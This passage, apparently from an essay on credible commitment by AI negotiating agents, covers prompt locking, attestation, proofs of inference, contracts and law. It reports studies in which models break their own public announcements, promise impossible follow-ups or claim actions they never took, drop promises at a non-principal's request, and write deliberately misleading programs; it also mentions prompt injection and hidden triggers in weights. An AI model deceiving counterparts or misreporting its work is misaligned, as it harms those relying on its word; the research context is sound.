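In a second experiment, reported in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models wrote their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose an action. Claude Opus 4.6 never departed from its announcements in a game that rewarded everyone according to the lowest effort in the group, but did so 61.9% of the time in the volunteering game. Llama 4 Maverick's rates ranged from 10.2% to 98.6% across games. A model's record in one kind of situation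 is therefore a poor guide to its record in another.

The models also differed in how they treated other agents' announcements. In a game where five diners split the bill equally, Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would. GPT-5.2 and Claude ordered the expensive dish whatever Llama announced. One Llama agent playing with four Claude agents averaged 0.02 points per round, against 2.62 for the Claude agents, and the gap lasted all ten rounds. Llama did slightly worse when it spoke last.

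A seller's promise not to go below $60 could affect buying agents differently. An agent that treats such announcements as binding would stop asking for a lower price, while one that treats them as non-binding would offer $45 anyway.

### Promises nobody can keep, and promises anyone can cancel

An agent can also promise something it cannot do. Suppose the seller's agent says, "If anyone pays less this month, I'll refund you the difference." Once the conversation ends, there may be no program running that could detect a cheaper sale.

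Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, tested chat assistants on 293 requests for later action, such as reminders and callbacks. When the assistants had no tools and no information about when they would run again, four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of responses, either by promising something impossible or by claiming to have done something they hadn't. The automated checker tended to flag too many failures, but the rate was at least 31.5% on the most lenient reading. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of responses, though it was also the judge.

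Giving an agent the right tool doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it. Even with a scheduler available, the open-weight models failed to make the scheduling call for 7.6% of the promises that needed one. Tang and colleagues count a promise as anchored only if the agent calls the necessary tool in the same turn. The buyer who wants the refund should ask for confirmation from the seller's order system, since a sentence in the chat doesn't show that the agent recorded anything.

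Someone else may then get the agent to drop its promise. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026), an assistant in a simulated workplace chat promised one employee that it would, for example, book a room once an agenda was final. GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise in 83% of runs when a colleague told it not to act, and in every run when the employee's manager did. Adding a paragraph that explained who could cancel a request almost completely stopped the model from dropping the promise without asking the employee first.

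Smaller models often made the opposite mistake. In 69% of runs, Qwen3.5-9B acknowledged the employee's own cancellation but carried out the task anyway. GPT-6 Luna's share of fully correct responses rose from 49% with a written policy alone to 83% when it also had a running list of its open promises. A seller whose agent makes promises to customers needs both the policy and the list. Otherwise, the agent could cancel a refund because of a warehouse manager's note, even though only the customer had the right to give it up.

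### Fixed instructions

The seller can lock the prompt for the length of the negotiation by giving the buyer a hash, a short code computed from the prompt that changes if even one character of the prompt changes. Alternatively, the company that hosts the agent can hold the prompt and refuse edits until a set date.

Having the host lock the system prompt, or publishing a hash of it, makes it harder for the seller to see a $45 offer, delete the price floor and accept. The lock is stronger, because a hash shows that the text hasn't changed but not that the agent is running on it.

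Under both methods, the model, the temperature and the stock record can still change. The methods also can't add content that the prompt lacks, so locking the instruction "follow current pricing guidance" doesn't fix the price.

Locking the prompt permanently would be risky for the seller, who might have typed $6 instead of $60 or might later find a scratch on the item. But anyone who can correct the prompt can also remove the price floor. A compromise is to delay changes, as in Schelling's example of a board of directors that could not meet for months. If every change requires seven days' notice, the seller can still fix mistakes but can't decide to change the prompt partway through an hour-long negotiation and have the change take effect before it ends.

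### A fixed policy, and how to prove it

A stronger commitment fixes the weights, decoding settings and instructions, and includes a record of the runtime inputs. The probability that the agent will breach is then fixed for every possible context. Proving this to a buyer without handing over the model is difficult.

One method relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that outside software, including the owner's operating system, can't read or alter. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes how such hardware proves what it is running, a process called remote attestation. The buyer sends a fresh random number. The hardware computes a hash of the program it has loaded, then signs the hash and the number with a secret key. The buyer checks the signature against the matching public key and compares the hash with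 that of the expected program. The random number prevents the seller from replaying an old answer.

*Attestable Audit* (2026) extends this to secret weights. The software that runs the model is open source, so the buyer can read it and confirm its hash. That software computes a fingerprint of the weights it loads and includes the fingerprint in the signed evidence. Separately, an auditing program on secure hardware tests the same weights and certifies a score, for instance on resistance to prompt injection. The buyer then knows that the model answering is the one that earned the score, without seeing its weights. An auditor could use the same method to certify how often a model breaches a price floor, so that each buyer wouldn't have to run thousands of trial negotiations.

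The buyer still has to trust the chip manufacturer. Duddu and He also exclude side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing or patterns of memory use.

Cryptographic proofs can replace trust in the hardware with mathematics. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a scheme in which the company running a model publishes a sealed commitment to the model's weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule. After each response, the company proves that its computation matched the commitment. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer, and the scheme aims to reveal nothing about the weights or prompts. Most earlier systems produced proofs for a simplified, whole-number version of the model, whose answers could differ from those of the real one. Song's method instead checks random samples of the real computation.

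This still takes a lot of computation. A proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, took about 450 seconds on a graphics processor. The guarantee is also loose, because by default a company could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. That is good enough for a customer checking whether the company has secretly substituted a cheaper model, but not for a buyer whose deal depends on one token, "accept" or "reject". Lowering the tolerance to 10% makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation and still allows a change of one token in a long reply.

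Song explicitly excludes such small changes, along with the truth of what the agent's tools report. It also excludes repeated draws, which matter even more in bargaining. The company contributes a random number to each draw and could try many numbers until it liked the result. Suppose the proven policy accepts $55 in 1% of draws and the seller has privately decided to take the offer. With 100 attempts, the seller has a 63% chance of at least one acceptance, and every attempt follows the policy exactly. To prevent this, the seller would have to fix its random number first, let the buyer add another, and count only the first run.

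Even then, the seller has committed only to odds. If the policy gives a 1% chance of accepting $55, a sale at $55 is consistent with the commitment, and no proof about the policy can rule it out. The odds still depend on what the agent reads, such as a note to clear the stock. Attesting the weights would not reveal a hidden trigger in them.

The record of runtime inputs helps only after the agent has replied, which is too late for the buyer to predict the reply. If the scaffold stores a hash of each file when the agent reads it, an auditor can later tell whether the seller changed the pricing file between the buyer's offer and the agent's reply. The buyer learns this without seeing the seller's costs.

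### Code that controls the sale

The seller can instead put a few lines of code between the agent and the order system. The code divides the payment by the quantity and rejects the order if the result is below $60. The agent may still write "deal" in reply to an offer of $55, but the system won't book the sale. This holds for any model at any temperature, whatever text an outsider has planted in the agent's input.

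It is also much easier to verify. The buyer needs only evidence that every order passes through a short program that anyone can read, rather than a proof about billions of weights. Secure hardware can attest to such a program with little overhead.

An agent that writes in natural language can get around it, though. The agent could accept $60 and add free shipping, a $20 carrying case or $15 off the next order, and the code would check only the $60. The seller can give each of these a field on the order form and subtract its value from the price. But the agent can always offer something the form has no field for, such as priority repairs for life. The seller could declare that only the form counts, but the agent would then have little more freedom than an online checkout.

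A rigid check also blocks deals that both sides would want. A customer who values the item at $50 can't buy it, although the seller would make $20. The agent also can't take $58 from someone who will collect a scratched item today. If the code refers such cases to a manager, buyers will try to reach the manager, and the floor will depend on how firmly the manager holds to it. The seller can also bypass the code by taking an order over the phone.

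### Programs that models write and hand over

A model can also write its whole bargaining strategy as a program and give the buyer a copy. The program then negotiates by itself. It might start at $90, lower the price by $5 after each refusal, and never go below $60.

That program never sells below its floor, but it bargains badly because a buyer who has read it will refuse six times and pay $60. The seller would do better with a program that names one price and never changes it. A vague prompt avoids this problem because the buyer can't work out a schedule of concessions from "be firm but fair".

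The buyer also has to understand the code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models 239 published strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84.2% after they scrambled every name in the code. Programs that used random numbers were harder to predict. Newer models would probably do better. A buyer can also often run the program, which is how the researchers found the correct answers.

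Code can also mislead people who only skim it. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents write programs against each other, only agents instructed to deceive made much use of feints, programs apparently designed mainly to mislead. Those agents didn't do much better than their opponents. The experiments covered two games, each with two players, so they provide little evidence about a negotiation over many terms.

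### Contracts and mediators

Code can also change the payoffs while leaving the agents free to act. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of getting self-interested agents to cooperate, including contracts that software enforces automatically.

One of their games was a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose both sign a contract that transfers 2 points from a lone defector to the cooperator. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating against a defector earns 2 instead of 0, so cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does.

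A mediator achieves something similar without payments. Players may let it act for them, and everyone knows its rule. For example, it might cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does, so a player who delegates can't end up cooperating alone.

Six models, instructed to maximize their own points, played four such games. They proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which to use. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation they achieved on average.

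| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Reputation, with a longer chain of past dealings | 23% |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract | 80% |

The binding arrangements, contracts and mediators, worked better than repeated play, which relies on the prospect of future dealings. But when Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which successful models gradually replaced unsuccessful ones, repeated play achieved about 99% of the possible gain, almost the same as contracts and mediators.

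A binding contract can still leave an agent with a poor result. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114% of the gain that full cooperation would have brought over mutual defection, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 56%. Tewolde and colleagues attribute Claude's result to being too nice to agents that sometimes defected.

These contracts need the consent of both sides, and a buyer gains nothing by signing one that penalizes the seller for selling cheaply. The seller has to commit to a price floor alone or with someone other than the buyer.

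### Holding the principal responsible

The law generally holds a business responsible for what its software tells customers. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled this out. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected what it took to be the airline's argument, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but companies can take it as a warning against blaming the chatbot.

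Software can also make contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a model law on automated contracting that takes the same basic approach. If the seller's agent accepts $70, the seller will usually have to deliver.

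A buyer who has read the floor may not be able to enforce a $55 sale. Agency law holds principals to deals that the other side reasonably believes the agent has authority to make, and this buyer knew the agent had no authority to sell at $55. Courts tend to treat software as a tool rather than a legal agent, but the law of mistake may lead to a similar result, since a buyer who knows an acceptance is an error often can't enforce it. If the buyer used an agent too, the court would have to decide whose knowledge counted. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known. It held that a cryptocurrency exchange had been wrong to cancel automated trades at about 250 times the market price.

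Disclosing the floor may therefore give the seller a legal reason to cancel a $55 sale. This right protects the seller from its own agent, but it doesn't commit the seller to anything, because the seller can also let the sale stand and make $25. Buyers know this, so the right to cancel won't deter many of them from trying to get that price.

To bind itself to a price, the seller has to owe somebody money if it sells for less. It could promise to refund earlier customers the difference if anyone pays less within a month. With ten customers who paid $62 each, a sale at $45 would earn $15 in profit but cost $170 in refunds. *Moffatt* suggests that customers could rely on such a promise even if a chatbot made it.

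A deposit works in much the same way. The seller leaves $30 with a third party, who keeps it if the seller sells below $60. Any such sale earns the seller less than $30, so the lost deposit would always exceed the profit. This is the enforceable bet in Schelling's example, with a seller in place of the house buyer.

The deposit changes what the seller wants, but the agent's output doesn't depend on what the seller wants. An agent that accepts $45 in 1% of negotiations will go on doing so until the seller fixes it. The deposit gives the seller a reason to fix it, because a seller expects to lose $6 per negotiation if the agent breaches in 20% of them, but 30 cents if it breaches in 1%. Buyers can therefore treat a seller's willingness to put up the deposit as evidence about how often the agent breaches, which they can't get from the prompt.

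Enforcement is harder, because the buyer and seller in a $45 sale both have a reason to keep it quiet. The third party could reward buyers who report a breach, but then a buyer could trick the agent into accepting $45 and collect both the discount and the reward. Regular checks of the seller's order records would avoid this problem. The agreement should also state whether the seller loses the deposit when a prompt injection causes the breach. Otherwise, the seller could blame any breach on prompt injection.

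### A harder case: reacting the same way to two threats

A price floor is unusually easy to commit to, because code can detect a payment below $60. Surrogate goals are much harder, since the principal needs the agent to respond to a harmless threat with the same probabilities as to a real one.

Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob tells his agent to care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. Burning it would cost her the same, and the threat should be just as persuasive, but if she carries it out, Bob's business is unharmed.

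Bob's agent has to give in to the burning threat about as often as it gives in to the advertising threat. Suppose it gives in to the advertising threat 40% of the time. If it gives in to the burning threat only 20% of the time, Alice will keep threatening to run the advertisements. If it gives in 60% of the time, Alice will switch to the burning threat, but Bob will lose his market more often than before.

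Oesterheld and colleagues tried three main methods.

- **Prompting.** They explained surrogate goals to the model, gave examples of how to tell the different kinds of threat apart, and asked it to adopt the goal.
- **Fine-tuning.** In the simplest version, they recorded the model's answers to ordinary threats and trained it to give the same answers to the matching money-burning threats.
- **A three-step scaffold.** The scaffold first asks the model whether the message contains a surrogate threat. If it does, a second request has the model rewrite it as the ordinary threat. A third request, in a new context, asks for a response to the rewritten version.

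The new context matters because a model given the original threat could take into account that burning money won't hurt Bob, which may make it less likely to give in. In the third step, the model receives only an ordinary threat. If the first two steps work perfectly, it must respond to that threat with its usual probabilities, however it makes the decision.

The researchers used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. Each scenario had an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. They sampled 20 responses per scenario to estimate how often the model gave in. Some models initially refused every threat, which would have made matching trivial, so the researchers rewrote the basic prompt to get more varied behavior.

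Their main measure was the average, over all scenarios, of:

(p_surrogate − p_ordinary)²

Here p_ordinary is the probability that the unmodified agent gives in to the ordinary threat, and p_surrogate is the probability that the modified agent gives in to the substitute. Zero means a perfect match, and 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 3 percentage points.

Twenty samples give only a rough estimate of each probability. If both true probabilities were 50%, random variation would produce an average squared difference of 0.025 between the estimates, equivalent to a gap of about 16 percentage points. Oesterheld and colleagues corrected for this noise, so some of their estimated squared differences are slightly below zero.

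Fine-tuning matched the two responses best, the three-step scaffold was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. But the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024, using 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing. GPT-3.5 also refused to rewrite so many threats that the scaffold produced results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning's small lead is therefore weak evidence that it would work better than the scaffold on a current model.

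The three-step method had the fewest side effects in another 1,216 scenarios, where money might burn without anyone making a threat, for instance in a bush fire. It changed the probability of the agent's choices by about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, while fine-tuning changed it by about 9. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5 points when the model reasoned first and by more than 10 when it didn't.

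Even a very good average score might not satisfy Alice, because she cares about the specific threat she is considering. A score of 0.001 could mean a 3-percentage-point gap in every scenario, or a 32-point gap in one scenario out of a hundred and none in the others. To detect a 3-point gap for her threat with reasonable confidence, she would need roughly 4,400 runs of each version if the agent gave in about half the time.

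Bob also has a motive to cheat. If Alice believes in the surrogate goal and threatens to burn her money, Bob would prefer an agent that always refuses, because he loses nothing when she carries out the threat. A disclosed prompt can't reassure her, since the experiment shows that a prompt alone produces a poor match even when the principal is sincere.

Bob could use secure hardware to prove that the three-step scaffold is running and that the third request contains only the rewritten threat. Alice would then need to test only whether the agent detects and rewrites threats correctly, not how often it gives in. The scaffold wouldn't determine the agent's decision, but it would make it much harder for the agent to treat the two threats differently.

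The method also depends on a simple choice between giving in and refusing. If Bob's agent could answer the advertising threat with a positive campaign of its own, that response would have no obvious equivalent when Alice threatened to burn money. Bob would have to decide what counted as the same reaction before he could commit his agent to it.
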